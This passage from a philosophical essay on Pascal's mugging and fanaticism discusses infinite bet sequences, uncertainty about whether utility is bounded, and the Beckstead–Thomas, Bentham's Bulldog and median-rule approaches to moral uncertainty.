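The remaining bets follow the same pattern. Winning each bet is half as likely as losing it, but a win gains more than twice what a loss takes away, so an agent that maximises expected utility accepts them all. If the first head is on toss 3, the agent wins 9 units on bet 2 and loses 10 on bet 3. It ends up exactly 1 unit worse off whichever toss gives the first head. An agent with a bounded utility function avoids this loss because the bets eventually require larger differences in utility than the bounds allow.

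The loss is certain only if the agent accepts infinitely many bets, which a finite agent can't do. After fifty bets, it has about a 4.4 × 10^-16 chance of winning 3.4 × 10^15 units and will otherwise almost certainly lose 1. This is very similar to the mugging, and a fanatic would consider it a good deal.

Much therefore depends on whether principles for finite gambles extend to infinite ones. *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* follows Russell and Isaacs in claiming that the usual arguments for the finite principles, such as money pumps, support the infinite versions equally well. A fanatic can reply that case-by-case reasoning breaks down when expectations are infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* describes this failure in the two-envelope puzzle, where one envelope can have the higher expectation whatever amount the other contains,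 although both have infinite expected utility overall. This explains how the fanatic's preferences arise but doesn't make them less damaging. Finite agents cannot entirely ignore the problem, since under the conditions of de Blanc's theorems an agent's own hypotheses already include an endless series with growing payoffs.

### Uncertainty about whether utility is bounded

An agent that finds these arguments persuasive but not conclusive should have some credence that value is unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this may be enough to make it fanatical. They suppose that each theory of value in which the agent has some credence ranks simple gambles by expected utility, and that the agent does the same with a utility function of its own. They also assume that if every theory says A is at least as good as B, the agent does not prefer B, and that it prefers A if at least one theory says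 A is better. A theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of those of the theories:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Every weight is positive, so if one of the theories is unbounded above, so is the sum.

For example, suppose the agent gives almost all the weight to the exponential function and one millionth to a linear function, v/k, which gives the first day about the same value. The linear part adds about 10^-12 × v to the utility of v days. At a credence of 10^-16, the mugger's promise of 10^18 days is still not worth a day, but a promise of more than 10^22 is. Giving the linear function so little weight therefore protects the agent only by increasing the number of days the mugger has to promise.

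Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing prizes that depend on which theory is true. Assuming equal credence in bounded and unbounded value, he finds it intuitive that 10 billion units if value is unbounded is better than 50,000 units if it is bounded. If value is unbounded, a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value is better than 10 billion units. By transitivity, a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value if value is unbounded is better than 50,000 units if it is bounded.

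Michael O'Connor objects in a comment that this assumes both theories measure value on a common scale. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he only needs to compare particular outcomes across the theories, such as the creation of different numbers of people. That is still a comparison between theories, so someone who thinks the two kinds of value are incommensurable can reject it. In Beckstead and Thomas's argument, the weights come from the agent's own preferences, so an agent that refuses to make any such comparison must have incomplete preferences or give up one of the argument's other assumptions.

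An agent that is certain value is bounded can still be fanatical if it doesn't know where the ceiling is and measures value on a common scale across the possible ceilings. Suppose each day is worth 1 unit up to some ceiling, and the agent has a credence of 1/2 that the ceiling is 4 days, 1/4 that it is 16, 1/8 that it is 64, and so on. Its expected utility for v days grows roughly as three times the square root of v, without limit. With a credence of 10^-16 in the mugger's promise, it would give up one day for a promised 10^32 days. To avoid this, its credence that the ceiling is at least C has to fall faster than 1/C. The agent then needs a payoff-sensitive prior over how much value there can be, instead of one over what the mugger can deliver.

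Beckstead and Thomas mention that an agent could reject the argument by following whichever theory it finds most credible, or by denying that there are any interesting norms for acting under uncertainty about value. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, propose another way, for theories that do share a scale. They use "fanaticism" to mean that a theory in which an agent has little credence dominates its choices, and prove that maximising expected value across theories leads to the most extreme form of it. In one of their alternatives, the agent ranks acts by the credence-weighted median of the theories' evaluations. An agent that is almost sure utility is bounded would then refuse the mugger whatever he promised. But when there are only two theories, the median rule gives no weight to the less credible one, even if the agent's credence in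 it is 49% and the act would be disastrous if it were true.
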